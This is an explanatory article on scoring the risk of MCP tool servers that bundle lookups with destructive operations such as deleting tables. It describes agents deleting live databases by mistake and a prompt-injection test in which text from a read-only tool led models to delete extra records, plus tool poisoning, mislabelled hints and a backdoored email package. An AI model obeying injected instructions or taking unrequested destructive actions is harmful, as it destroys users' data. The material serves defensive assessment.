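# Risk scoring for tool servers that mix read-only and destructive operations

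## What a tool server is and what its risk score decides

A tool server is a program that offers a bundle of operations, or tools, to applications that run a language model. One tool might look up a customer's address, another might send an email, and another might delete a table from a database. An AI agent is a language model that calls such tools as it works through a task in several steps, often with little human supervision. Risk scoring rates the harm those calls could cause, as a number or a level, so that somebody can decide what the agent may use. Many servers bundle harmless lookups with irreversible operations, and the main difficulty is that a single score for the bundle may hide the riskiest operation.

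Most of the evidence comes from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data. Anthropic introduced MCP in November 2024.

### One call, from request to effect

Suppose a company keeps its customer records in a database, and an employee asks an assistant which customers in Leeds have not ordered since March. MCP calls the assistant the host, meaning the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls to servers. When the host connects to the database server, it sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns a list of its tools. According to *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, each entry has a name, a description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool takes. An entry may also carry annotations, which are optional labels for the tool's behaviour.

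The host gives this catalogue to the model with the employee's question. The model selects a tool and writes the arguments. The host sends both to the server in a `tools/call` message, and the server runs its own code, logs in to the database and returns the result. The model then either answers the employee or calls another tool.

When a model uses a tool server, it decides which function runs and when, whereas with an ordinary software library the developer's code fixes both. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) identifies this difference as new to MCP. The model only produces text, and the server makes any change to the database, with whatever rights its account has there.

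The customer-database server in this exchange is an invented example. It has 20 tools:

| Tools | Number | Label | What a call can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lookups | 16 | read-only | return customer or order records |
| `run_query` | 1 | read-only | run any SQL statement |
| Tools that add or edit records | 2 | write | create a record or change one |
| `delete_table` | 1 | destructive | remove a whole table and its contents |

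SQL, the standard language for working with databases, can delete data as well as read it. If the model passes `run_query` a statement that begins with SELECT, the tool reads data. If it passes DROP TABLE, the tool does what `delete_table` does, provided that the server's database account has the right to delete. The tool is therefore argument-dependent, meaning that its input determines whether it is harmless or destructive. The Model Context Protocol specification contains a similar sample tool, `execute_sql`, whose schema describes the query as a plain string. One of the example server's 20 tools is labeled destructive, but under their schemas at least two can be.

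### How common the mixture is

Servers that both read and act are common. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) covers 19,388 public MCP servers from GitHub and Smithery, a registry of servers, with 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the conversation. Human validators who labelled samples of the tools agreed with the model 81% of the time. Only 36% of the tools were action tools, but 58% of the servers (11,174) had at least one.

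Action tools make up a larger share when measured by use. Their share of all tool use rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies, mainly because developers adopted general-purpose tools that control a browser or a computer. (A chart caption in the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the same study, gives the starting share as 24%.) The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

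Stein had no record of actual tool calls, so he estimated use from package downloads, which were available for 3,854 of the servers. He counted each installation as one use of every tool on the server. One installation of the customer-database server would add 20 uses, even if no agent ever called `delete_table`. The trend therefore reflects what developers install, and perhaps mostly what they try out.

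It is not a trend in destructive tools either, since an action tool may only add a calendar entry. Destructive tools can also be missed. Stein's instructions to the classifying model list database queries under perception, so a tool like `run_query` could easily count as read-only even if it can also delete data.

In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a smaller count of tools that are destructive in the stricter sense. Their definition was still broad and covered any tool that can be made to permanently erase or overwrite data, send a message, transfer money or execute whatever command it receives. Of the 1,519 tools they found in 40 code repositories from the official MCP registry, 319, about a fifth, met it. Language models labelled the tools, and a human check on another sample suggested that the models tended to count some reversible actions as destructive,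 so the true share may be a little lower. This is far less than the 65% figure might suggest, and it is consistent with servers that have a few dangerous tools among many harmless ones.

### How an unwanted deletion happens

The simplest cause is that the model misreads the task. An employee asks the assistant to clear out the test customers, the model calls `delete_table` on a table that holds both test and real customers, and the server executes the call. Stein cites reports of production agents deleting live databases by mistake.

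In a prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, an email or a customer's notes field. The model receives the user's request and the results of its tool calls as text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the outsider's. Yao and colleagues tested this with a small server for managing notes. In each run, the user wanted to see all the notes and get rid of a single one, "old draft". When the agent called the read-only tool for listing notes, the titles came back with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. When the server had no confirmation step of its own, the models carried out the extra deletion in 180 of 400 runs.

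Results varied widely around the average, from GPT-4o-mini, which deleted the tax records in all 80 of its runs, to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which never deleted them. All five models were low-cost, and the software connecting them to the server did not ask the user for approval before a call, so the result does not show how often a stronger model behind an approval prompt would delete the records. It does show that text from a read-only tool can lead a model to call a destructive one.

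In both of these cases the server works as its developer intended, but a server may also be faulty. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes open-source agents that passed on tool arguments without checking them, which let attackers run arbitrary commands through a legitimate interface.

The people behind a server may also be dishonest. A post on the Model Context Protocol project's blog acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. Harmful code may also be added in a later version. IT Brief UK relayed the security firm Island's account of postmark-mcp, a package that impersonated the Postmark brand. Its publishers released a series of clean-looking versions, then added a backdoor that copied emails to an attacker's address. Inspecting an early version would not have revealed a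 problem.

### Risk, flaws and capabilities

Risk in the usual definition is likelihood times impact:

risk = likelihood × impact

In a hypothetical example, a lookup fails once in 100 calls and each failure wastes a minute, so the expected loss is 0.6 seconds per call. A deletion fails once in 10,000 calls, but each failure takes 40 hours to repair, so the expected loss is 14.4 seconds per call. That is 24 times as much, even though the deletion fails one-hundredth as often.

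Impact depends largely on the tool and the data it can reach, which an assessor can examine in advance. Likelihood depends on the model, the host, who can put text in front of the model and how often the agent works unsupervised, and most of these vary between installations. An assessor who doesn't know where a server will run can therefore judge severity, meaning how bad the worst plausible result of a call would be, much better than how likely that result is.

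Security teams are used to scoring vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that make a program do something its developers did not intend. In a typical case described by the NSA, MCP Inspector, a program for testing servers during development, accepted unverified input, so an attacker could use crafted messages to run code on the machine. The flaw was listed in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-49596, and the developers fixed it in version 0.14.1, which ended the problem for anyone who installed the update.

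A capability is something the server is meant to do. The same guidance describes the MCP server for GitHub, to which users gave blanket access to act on their behalf. Its tools could then read and write across a user's private and public repositories, and malicious or compromised tools could copy private material into a public repository. This danger came from the breadth of the access, so the remedy is to grant less access, not to correct a line of code.

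The usual security scan looks for flaws in a tool's code, so it can miss the danger of a tool that works as intended. A `delete_table` tool with no bugs will pass, even though it can delete a table. The clean result is accurate about the quality of the code, but a buyer would be wrong to treat it as a measure of how dangerous the tool is.

However, the two are not entirely separate. If one of the 16 fixed lookups handled its input carelessly, an attacker could put a whole SQL statement in the field for a customer's name, and the lookup could then do what `run_query` does. The damage to the database would be the same, even though the lookup has a vulnerability and `run_query` is working as advertised. A risk score has to account for both, and it helps to record which is which, because a developer can patch the lookup, while `run_query` will stay just as dangerous until somebody restricts or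 removes it.

### What the score is for

People use risk scores for tool servers to decide whether to admit a server, which of its tools to enable, and which calls need a person's approval. A single number should not be used for all three decisions, because the first is about a whole server, the second about individual tools, and the third about individual calls.

The decision to admit a server covers the whole bundle of tools and the people who publish it. Relevant evidence includes known flaws, signs of neglect and the worst thing any tool in the bundle can do. The NSA advises organisations to choose projects that are still actively supported, to put a server's code through their most stringent audit, and to run servers locally where they can. Because the outcome is a yes or a no, a single risk level for the server at least suits the decision. The decision matters because, according to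 the Model Context Protocol blog, most applications treat installing a server as the sign that the user trusts it, and make no further distinction.

A server score doesn't help the company choose which tools to enable, because it is the same for all 20. The company might want the 16 lookups but not an agent that deletes tables, in which case it needs a score for each tool and an application that lets it enable tools individually. Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 77.2% had some control for enabling or disabling servers or tools. The tool scores also have to reflect what each tool can do. If the company trusts the labels and disables only `delete_table`, the model can still drop a table through `run_query`.

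An approval step holds a single call until a person allows it. In the same study, 37.2% of the applications had one. In the rest, the model can run any enabled tool without approval. Even a good tool score is too coarse to decide which calls need approval. An employee may send dozens of SELECT statements through `run_query` in a day, and a prompt before each would soon become a nuisance, but a DROP TABLE through the same tool should wait for approval. The approval rule therefore has to depend on the call's arguments as well as the tool's name.

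## Finding out what each tool can do

An assessor needs to know what a tool can do before scoring it. To find out, they list every tool on the server, read the developer's labels, and check those labels against other evidence.

### Listing the tools

The assessor gets the list of tools with the same `tools/list` request that a host sends. A long list arrives in pages, each with a marker for requesting the next, so an assessor who stops at the first page may miss tools.

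The list can also depend on the caller's credential (the password, key or token sent with the request), because the Model Context Protocol specification allows a server to return only the tools that the credential permits. If the company's assessor connects to the customer-database server with a restricted test account, `delete_table` may be missing from the list, even though an agent whose account has more permissions would receive it. The assessor should therefore use the credential that the agent will use.

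A server may add or remove tools at any time. It could also offer different tools on different connections until the specification's 28 July 2026 revision ended this, according to the list of changes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Two connections opened at the same moment with the same credential should now receive the same list of tools, although a server built for an earlier revision may still give them different lists.

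For each tool, the assessor records the name, description, argument schema and labels, along with the date, the server's version and the credential used. If the developer left out a label, the assessor should record it as missing, because a missing label does not always mean "false".

### What the labels mean

MCP defines four yes-or-no labels for a tool's behaviour, and the specification calls them hints because nothing guarantees that they are accurate.

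| Hint | Meaning when true | Value if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | the tool may delete or overwrite things; if false, it only adds them | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may deal with outside parties, as a web search does | true |

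To interpret a tool's labels, a host starts with `readOnlyHint`. If it is true, the tool changes nothing and `destructiveHint` has no meaning. If it is false or missing, the host checks `destructiveHint` and treats a missing value as true. The host therefore treats a tool with no labels as one that can delete or overwrite data.

The Model Context Protocol blog describes these defaults as deliberately cautious. The project made the labels optional so that developers could publish a server with little effort, but hosts then needed a rule for unlabeled tools. A cautious rule makes sense because a needless confirmation prompt takes a few seconds, whereas an unconfirmed deletion could take days to repair.

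A programmer can easily lose the cautious default by accident. In the Model Context Protocol library for Python, a missing hint has the value `None`, which Python treats as false in a yes-or-no test, so a host that simply tests `destructive_hint` will handle an unlabelled tool as harmless. The documentation for the protocol's C# library tells clients to assume true when the value is missing.

Even an accurate hint can be misleading. A developer can truthfully set `idempotentHint` to true on `delete_table`, because deleting the same table twice has no more effect than deleting it once. The hint means that a retry is safe, but it doesn't make a mistaken first call any less harmful.

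The wording of `destructiveHint` causes a larger problem. A developer could reasonably set it to false for a tool that sends email, because the tool deletes nothing and only adds a message to somebody's inbox, but nobody can unsend the email. Yao and colleagues count sending, publishing and paying as destructive, and assessors who do the same will miss some of these tools if they rely on `destructiveHint`. A true `openWorldHint` is a clue, but a developer would also set it to true for a web search.

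### The dispute over hints

Before MCP's developers adopted the labels, they disagreed about how useful they were. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, thought the information would be very useful if a client could trust it. But he couldn't see how a client would use a flag known to be untrustworthy, and he raised this problem during the review of the original proposal. Basil Hosmer went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, including the tool's display title.

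There is also a case for keeping the labels. A company that runs its own servers behind a login can reasonably trust their labels and base rules on them, though someone who has just installed an unknown server from the internet cannot. The Model Context Protocol blog adds that a program enforcing a company's rules can use an imperfect label if it also consults other signals.

The labels entered the specification in March 2025 as part of a compromise. The specification calls every label a hint, requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and lets each client decide how much weight to give them.

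This leaves the client to decide whom to trust, and even an honest publisher can be wrong. The company may have good reason to trust the developer of the customer-database server, but the developer may have mislabelled `run_query` as read-only by thinking only of the SELECT statements that employees would send.

A dishonest developer gains something by labelling a destructive tool read-only, because some hosts will then skip the confirmation prompt, but has little to gain by labelling a lookup destructive. An assessor can therefore raise a tool's risk rating as soon as it is labelled destructive, but lower the rating of a tool labelled read-only only after checking the label. The Model Context Protocol documentation is stricter and says clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers, although wrongly trusting a destructive label causes only some inconvenience.

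### Proposals for richer labels

The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol lists no changes to tool annotations, and the specification still requires clients to distrust annotations from untrusted servers.

In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol blog listed five proposals for more labels. Two were drafts. GitHub and OpenAI wrote one of these together after running into gaps in production, and it would add labels for trust and data sensitivity. The other would add a broad set of labels for governance and user interfaces. The remaining three proposals, `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at an earlier stage. The project was forming an interest group to consider all five together, partly because some of the new labels would help a client recognise dangerous combinations of tools.

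The interest group's page on Model Context Protocol now lists six proposals. The project's own list still marks the trust and governance proposals as drafts, along with a proposal for checks before a call. Under the project's process, a draft has a sponsor and is under informal review, but has not yet reached the formal stage. The interest group can recommend changes but cannot make them.

An organisation that runs both the server and the host can add its own labels in the meantime. Each tool has a `_meta` field that accepts custom entries, which could be used to label tools that send money, for instance. Off-the-shelf hosts will ignore these labels because they aren't programmed to use them.

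### How servers use the labels

The largest count of labels comes from Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*. They copied the whole official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and found 18,688 distinct servers. They left out about half because these had no remote address and could only be run locally. They sent an anonymous `tools/list` request to each of the other 9,234, and 4,838 returned at least one tool. Nearly all the rest failed to connect. The 4,838 servers returned 98,291 tools in total, with a median of 11 per server.

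Servers set `destructiveHint` on 65.8% of the tools, but on most of those they also set `readOnlyHint` to true, which makes `destructiveHint` meaningless. Only 12.9% of all tools had a `destructiveHint` that applied, and 3.1%, about 3,000 tools, were declared destructive.

The 3.1% figure for destructive tools leaves out the 26.0% of tools that had no labels at all. Under the specification's defaults, a client has to treat every unlabeled tool as destructive. Counting them raises the share to at least 29.1%, almost ten times as large.

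Trofimov and Novikov also recorded only what servers declare and called no tools, so a tool like `run_query` would appear in their data as read-only. An email tool would be missing from the 3.1% if its developer considered sending email additive. Their requests were anonymous, so a server that shows its more powerful tools only to authorised callers could have left those tools off the list.

One publisher distorts some of the other results. It supplied 1,274 of the servers and 45.0% of the tools, all with the four hints filled in. The most common combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covered 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% without this publisher. A complete set of labels may therefore come from a template, so it does not show that a developer thought about each tool.

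With the publisher removed, the share of tools that declare a destructive operation hardly changes, at 3.2%. But the share with no labels rises to 47.2%, so a client following the defaults would have to treat at least half of the remaining tools as destructive.

In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) studied some of the servers this census left out. He drew 400 at random from 7,258 registry servers that users install as packages and run on their own machines. He tried to start each one once, without repairing it or supplying credentials, and 195 worked. Of their 2,766 tools, 58.8% had no labels.

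When Afsar ran the same test on a hand-picked set of well-known servers, the share without labels was only 41.5%. The comparison is rough because only 16 servers in that set worked. Still, the difference is consistent with developers of well-known servers labelling their tools more often. If so, a study of popular servers would overstate how common labelling is.

Servers in the random draw labelled everything or nothing. Of the 194 that offered any tools, 72 labelled every tool and 122 labelled none. (An earlier, unreleased run had found four servers with partial labelling, and Afsar reports the disagreement without explaining it.)

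*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a lower rate of labelling in another sample, and the rates differ widely overall:

| Sample | Tools | Tools with at least one label |
|---|---|---|
| Remote registry servers (Trofimov and Novikov) | 98,291 | 74.0% |
| The same without the largest publisher | about 54,000 | 52.8% |
| Randomly drawn local packages (Afsar) | 2,766 | 41.2% |
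| *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The samples differ too much for any one of these figures to represent MCP as a whole, but every sample contains many unlabelled tools. If the customer-database server had no labels, the default would classify all 20 of its tools as destructive. A host could safely act on that classification, but the assessor would need information beyond the labels to help the company tell a customer lookup from `delete_table`.

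### Checking the labels

The easiest check is to read the names, descriptions and schemas. The assessor looks for words such as "delete", "send" or "pay", and for arguments that accept free text, such as a query, a command or a file path. Software can do this on a large scale. In *Exposed by Design* (2026), Li and Gao sorted the tool definitions in 67,057 registry entries into safety categories by matching patterns in the text.

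This check can only find what the developer wrote down, and developers often write little. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities*, all 1,856 tools had a name, a description and a schema, but 65.19% had only a basic description and 7.00% had one with any security-related information. The sample `execute_sql` tool in the Model Context Protocol specification is typical. It is described as executing SQL on Google Cloud Spanner, a database service, and its query argument is described as "The SQL query to execute". The assessor can't learn from either description whether the server would refuse a deletion. A free-text argument is a reason to suspect a tool, but the assessor still has to find out what happens to the text.

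Reviewers can find out what a tool can do by reading its source code. In a guide for their reviewers, Yao and colleagues say to read the code as text, at one fixed version, and never to run or install it. A tool named `delete_file`, for example, counts as destructive if its code calls the function that removes a file. They also tell reviewers to ignore any instructions inside the code. This matters when the reviewer is a language model, because a dishonest developer could write a comment telling it to mark the tool as safe.

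On the customer-database server, the assessor would first read the code for `run_query` and find that it sends its argument to the database unchanged. For the 16 lookups, the assessor would check that the code passes a customer's name to the database only as a value, so that nobody can inject SQL through the name field. The assessor would also check whether "write" is a fair label for the tools that add or edit records. An edit overwrites the old value, but if the server saves the old version first, the company can undo the edit and the label is fair.

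Reading the code may also turn up tools that the server does not list. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) identifies 19 reported issues in which a tool in the code never became available to clients in a usable form. A destructive tool hidden by such a fault does no harm for now, but it could appear once somebody fixes the fault.

An assessor often has no code to read. According to Afsar, 49.7% of the servers in the official registry were available only as remote services, which run on the publisher's machines, by 22 August 2026. Some publishers release their code, but a customer can't easily confirm that the service runs the same version. The code may also call another company's service to do the work. The assessor can then see the outgoing request but has to rely on documentation for what happens next.

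In a sandboxed run, the assessor calls the tools in an isolated environment and looks for changes. The company could copy its database structure, fill it with invented customers, and compare the contents before and after each call. A lookup that changes a record is wrongly labelled read-only. If `run_query` receives a DROP TABLE statement and the table disappears, the tool can destroy data.

A test shows only what happened with the arguments the assessor tried. If the assessor had sent `run_query` only SELECT statements, it would have looked like another lookup tool. A tool may also behave differently later, as postmark-mcp did when a new version included a backdoor. Many servers don't run without extra work. In Afsar's sample of 400, 150 failed to start properly and another 53 needed credentials. The customer can't isolate a remote service in this way, though a publisher may offer a test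 account.

Finally, the assessor checks the account that the tool server uses to log in to the database. The database refuses any statement that the account has no right to execute, so if the account can only read, a DROP TABLE statement sent through `run_query` fails. A database administrator can look up the account's rights in a few minutes. Those rights limit what any tool using the account can do to the database, including a tool whose code nobody has read.

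This check shows why mixing harmless and destructive tools is itself a problem. `delete_table` works only if the server's account has the right to delete tables. If all 20 tools use the same account, `run_query` has that right too, and an attacker could use it through any lookup tool with a SQL injection flaw. If the server had no destructive tools, the developer could have used a read-only account, which would have made the read-only label on `run_query` accurate.

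The credential sets an upper limit on what the tools can do, but a tool may do much less. A tool that only runs a fixed customer lookup may never delete anything, even if its account can delete everything. The limit also applies only to the systems the credential gives access to. A server running on an employee's laptop may be able to delete the employee's files even if its database account is read-only.

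The work is manageable for one server. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 servers, using automated analysis followed by manual checks. The manual checks took an average of 21 seconds per tool to establish what it could do and 42 seconds for test runs. At that pace, the 20 tools of the customer-database server would take 21 minutes. An assessor doing the whole job by hand would probably need longer, because the study started from automated results and was looking for tools that attackers could exploit to steal data. Even at ten times the effort, the work would take about half a working day, and most servers have fewer tools. The median was 11 tools in the census and 8 in Afsar's sample.

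None of these studies measures how often a label is false. Researchers would need to compare the labels of a large set of tools with the tools' code, or with what the tools do when run. Trofimov and Novikov acknowledge that their census can't show the gap between declared and actual behaviour. *Exposed by Design* covers tests of live servers, but those tests look for vulnerabilities.

The guide from Yao and colleagues comes closest, because it has reviewers decide from the code whether a tool is destructive and then record whether the server sends a `destructiveHint`. But its lowest category covers every destructive tool with neither a confirmation step nor that hint. That category therefore groups unlabelled tools, which leave the client to apply the cautious default, with tools falsely labelled read-only, which switch that default off.

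Comparing studies doesn't give the missing figure either. Yao and colleagues classed about a fifth of their tools as destructive, while 3.1% of the tools in the census were declared destructive. The samples are different, and Yao and colleagues also counted sending and paying as destructive, so only an unknown part of the gap comes from missing or false labels.

### Tools whose effect depends on their arguments

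A hint applies to a whole tool, but the effect of `run_query` depends on the statement it receives. An assessor can rate such a tool by the worst call it permits, ask the developer to split it, or have software judge each call as it arrives.

Rating a tool by the worst call it permits fits the wording of the hints. `destructiveHint` is true if the tool "may" make destructive changes, so one permitted deletion is enough, however rarely it happens. Under this rule, `run_query` should have `readOnlyHint` set to false and `destructiveHint` set to true.

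The schema, the code and the credential together determine what a tool is permitted to do. If the schema of `run_query` let the model choose only from three prepared reports, the worst a call could do is run one of them. With free text and an account that can delete tables, a call could delete the company's customer records. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an account with full administrator rights can even use SQL to start other programs on the machine.

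The drawback of this rating is that it barely reflects ordinary use. Nearly every call to `run_query` might be a harmless lookup of customers in Leeds, yet the tool gets the same label as `delete_table`. The problem is greater with tools that control a browser or a whole computer, because they can do almost anything and so all get the same rating.

The developer could remove the ambiguity by replacing `run_query` with one tool for reading data and another for changing it. The company could then enable only the first. The two tools need separate database accounts because it is hard to tell reading from writing by inspecting a query's text. A filter that accepts any statement beginning with SELECT can let through a second statement after a semicolon, and in some databases a SELECT statement can call a stored function that deletes records. If the reading tool's account has no right to change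 anything, the database blocks both.

Splitting is simpler when a tool has a fixed set of actions, such as an `action` argument that can be "list", "update" or "delete". The July 2026 revision allows schemas with conditional rules, so a developer who doesn't split such a tool can at least specify which arguments go with which action. The assessor can then read the actions in the schema, but all three still share one set of hints. An assessor examining somebody else's server usually can't split a tool and has to ask the developer to do it or work without the split.

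Judging each call is the most precise method because it can allow a SELECT statement and block a DROP TABLE. The server can do this itself. In the July 2026 release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026), the head of product at Supabase, a database company, welcomes a new way for its tools to ask the user before running a query that would delete data. The server responds to the call with a question, and the host gets the user's reply and resends the call with the reply attached. This works only if the server recognises every statement that deletes data and its publisher is honest.

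A company may prefer to check calls outside the server, at a gateway that all its agents' traffic passes through. The July 2026 revision makes this easier for remote servers by putting the tool's name in a header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. Arguments appear in headers only if the developer marks them for copying. In the specification's `execute_sql` example, the developer marks the region where the query will run but not the query. A gateway that reads only the headers could block that tool completely, but it couldn't tell SELECT from DROP TABLE.

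Software that judges calls does not give the assessor a rating before any calls have taken place. Labels that change from one call to the next might help, and the Model Context Protocol interest group lists them as an open question. Until such labels exist, the assessor should record the tool's worst permitted call in the inventory, even if the company plans to split the tool or check its calls.

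For the customer-database server, suppose that the checks came out as described above and that all the tools share one account with the right to delete tables. The inventory then looks like this:

| Tools | Developer's label | Assessor's finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 fixed lookups | read-only | read-only | the code treats input purely as values; test calls changed nothing |
| `run_query` | read-only | destructive, depending on its arguments | the code passes on any SQL; the account can delete tables |
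| 2 tools that add or edit records | write | write | the server saves the old version before an edit |
| `delete_table` | destructive | destructive | a test call removed a table |

The finding for `run_query` holds only for this account. If the company moved the tool to an account that can only read, the assessor could classify it as read-only, so the inventory should name the account next to the finding.

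## Scoring one tool

A tool score is a number or level that rates the harm a tool can do. The assessor bases it on the worst call in the inventory. For `run_query`, that call is a statement that deletes a table. The assessor should record separately each fact about the call that affects the score before combining them, so that somebody else can dispute one without rejecting the rest.

### Severity and likelihood

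| Factor | Question for the assessor | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of action | Does the call read, add, change, delete, send, pay or run code? | severity |
| Reversibility | What can somebody put back afterwards, and at what cost? | severity |
| Extent | How many records, people or systems can one call affect? | severity |
| Sensitivity | How much do the affected data, people or money matter? | severity |
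| Ease of an unwanted call | How could a mistake or an attacker lead to this call? | likelihood |

The kind of action gives only a rough ranking of risk. A tool that deletes one order at a time can do less damage per call than one that edits every customer's address at once. The schema or the code often shows how much one call can affect. For example, an email tool that accepts one recipient is safer than the same tool with a field for a mailing list.

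Sensitivity depends more on the company using the tool than on the tool itself. Deleting a table of invented test customers is a nuisance, while deleting the real customer table could stop the company from trading. The publisher of the server cannot know which table an agent will reach, so a score in a public catalogue rests on an assumption about the data that the company should check.

Likelihood depends partly on the tool. A vague description, a free-text argument or a name very close to another tool's makes a mistaken call easier. It depends mostly on the installation, though. For example, an approval step makes losing the table less likely, but if somebody approves the wrong call, the company loses just as much data.

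Some methods add severity and likelihood together. DREAD, an established way of rating security threats, has two factors for severity (damage and affected users) and three for likelihood (reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability). In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied DREAD to MCP, where they identified 57 threats. They scored tool poisoning, an attack that hides instructions in a tool's description, at 46.5 out of 50.

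A total that high is easy to interpret because every factor must be high, but totals in the middle are harder. Suppose each factor is worth up to 10 points. A threat with 10 for damage, 10 for affected users and 2 for each of the other factors totals 26, and so does a threat with 4 for damage, 4 for affected users and 6 for each of the others. The company might want to block the first and only log the second, but it could not tell them apart by their totals.

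A company with limited time still has good reason to combine severity and likelihood at some point, so that it doesn't spend all of that time on disasters that almost never happen. But they can't be combined until somebody knows where the server will run, so a score distributed with the tool should cover only severity, with a separate note of anything about the tool that makes mistakes more likely.

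### What reversibility involves

It is tempting to record reversibility as a yes or a no. Trofimov and Novikov, who carried out the census of labels, argue that the effects of a tool call do not fit on a single scale from reversible to irreversible. They describe operations by five properties:

| Property | Meaning | `delete_table` |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotence | repeating the call adds no further effect | yes |
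| Invertibility | another operation can undo the effect | no, unless somebody restores a backup |
| Timing and control | when the effect reaches the outside world, and whether the caller can hold it back | at once, with no preview |
| Determinism | the same call always has the same effect | yes |
| Commutativity | two operations give the same result in either order | not with an edit to the same table |

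An operation can have one of these properties and lack another. Adding 1 to a counter commutes with other additions but isn't idempotent, because a repeated call adds another 1. Deleting a record is idempotent but doesn't commute with edits, because an edit that arrives after the deletion has no record to change.

Severity depends most on invertibility, which an assessor can easily overestimate. In one of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with €1,500 for a trip books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both calls succeed, but the total is €1,600, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels both bookings. This removes the hotel booking, but the flight is non-refundable and the €900 is lost.

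If a server has both `book_flight` and `cancel_flight`, the assessor has to find out what a cancellation refunds before treating bookings as reversible. The answer may depend on the arguments, because the same booking tool may sell both refundable and non-refundable tickets. In that case, the tool's worst permitted call is booking a non-refundable ticket.

An undo operation can work perfectly and still leave the harm in place. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that sends an offer to a supplier and withdraws it after the supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal does not reverse what the supplier did. Similarly, if an agent changes a delivery address by mistake, the customer-database server can quickly restore the old one, but it cannot bring back a parcel already sent to the wrong house.

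An undo operation can't reverse these outside reactions, so the only remedy is to control when other people see the effect. A tool might return a quote without booking anything, do a dry run, or place a hold that expires. Trofimov and Novikov argue for such controls with the example of an agent that sends a job applicant an offer letter while approval is still pending and is then refused. A tool that saves the letter as a draft should get a much lower risk score than one that sends it immediately, as long as the agent has no other tool for sending the draft.

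Idempotence matters when a call's outcome is unknown. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and the connection fails before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, it may pay twice. If it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. A payment tool that detects repeated requests prevents a double payment, but not a payment to the wrong person.

Repeating an edit can make it impossible to undo. If the customer-database server kept only one old version of each record, an agent that repeated a mistaken edit after a timeout would replace the saved original with the mistaken value. The assessor should therefore check how many versions the server keeps.

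Determinism affects how much an assessor can learn from a test. If a tool uses a language model to decide which records are duplicates and then merges them, it may merge the right ones in a test and the wrong ones later. Commutativity depends on pairs of operations, so a single tool's score can't fully express it. It matters when several agents change the same records, and the assessor can record it in a note.

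MCP's `idempotentHint` doesn't let a client mark two requests as the same payment, and no MCP hint indicates whether a client can undo an effect, preview it or check whether it happened. The assessor has to look for those features in the tool's schema, description and code.

Trofimov and Novikov built their model to judge whether a workflow's surviving effects are consistent with its outcome, and they do not turn it into a score. The model also does not cover security violations or false declarations. For scoring, the five properties can be reduced to what would still be lost after the best available repair and how much money or time the repair would take. For the hotel, that is nothing, or perhaps a fee. For the flight, it is €900. For the deleted table, it is every change since the last backup and the hours somebody spends restoring it.

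### How existing schemes weigh the factors

Several products already score MCP tools, and their documentation shows what their makers consider important. None of the descriptions below includes a test of whether the scores match actual harm, so they explain the scoring methods without showing that the scores are accurate.

Lunar.dev's *Risk Scoring* describes a two-layer scheme for MCPX, its product for managing companies' MCP servers. In the first layer, software gives each tool a weight for its type of action, from 1 for low-impact actions such as listing to 100 for actions such as "destroy". It then adjusts the score for the tool's category (data, infrastructure, code or observability) and for warning signs in the description, such as access to files, secrets or cloud services. In the second layer, a language model scores the tool from 0 to 100 against a rubric and explains the score in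 writing. This happens in a sandbox evaluation, before an administrator adds the server to the company's catalogue. Boomi's *Risk scoring* describes the same scheme in almost the same words, so the two documents are evidence of one method.

The first layer covers the kind of action well and uses the category as a rough measure of sensitivity. It accounts for extent and reversibility only as far as the action word implies them. Lunar.dev does not explain how the adjustments combine with the weight, or what happens when they apply to an action that already has 100 points.

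A larger problem is that the warning signs come from the description, and a short description can contain fewer of them. A tool described only as "Runs a query" may therefore score lower than one whose developer explains that the query can delete data. The second layer may correct this if the model accounts for what the schema permits. Even if it doesn't, an administrator can check the model's written reason.

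PolicyLayer's *MCP tool risk levels* describes a simpler scheme, in which a tool's risk level depends mainly on whether its effects can be reversed. The company sells a service that checks tool calls against a customer's rules. PolicyLayer rates deletion and payments Critical, tools whose effects depend on their arguments High, reversible changes Medium and reading Low. It classifies each tool by its name, description and schema, and quotes the evidence.

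An administrator can understand every level of this approach in a sentence. But it puts `run_query` at High and `delete_table` at Critical, even though the same account lets both remove the same table. This matters because PolicyLayer recommends blocking Critical tools by default and requiring a person's approval, while for High tools it mainly recommends limiting how often agents call them and checking the arguments. If the classifier relied on the developer's description of `run_query` as a tool for reading, it would put the tool at Low.

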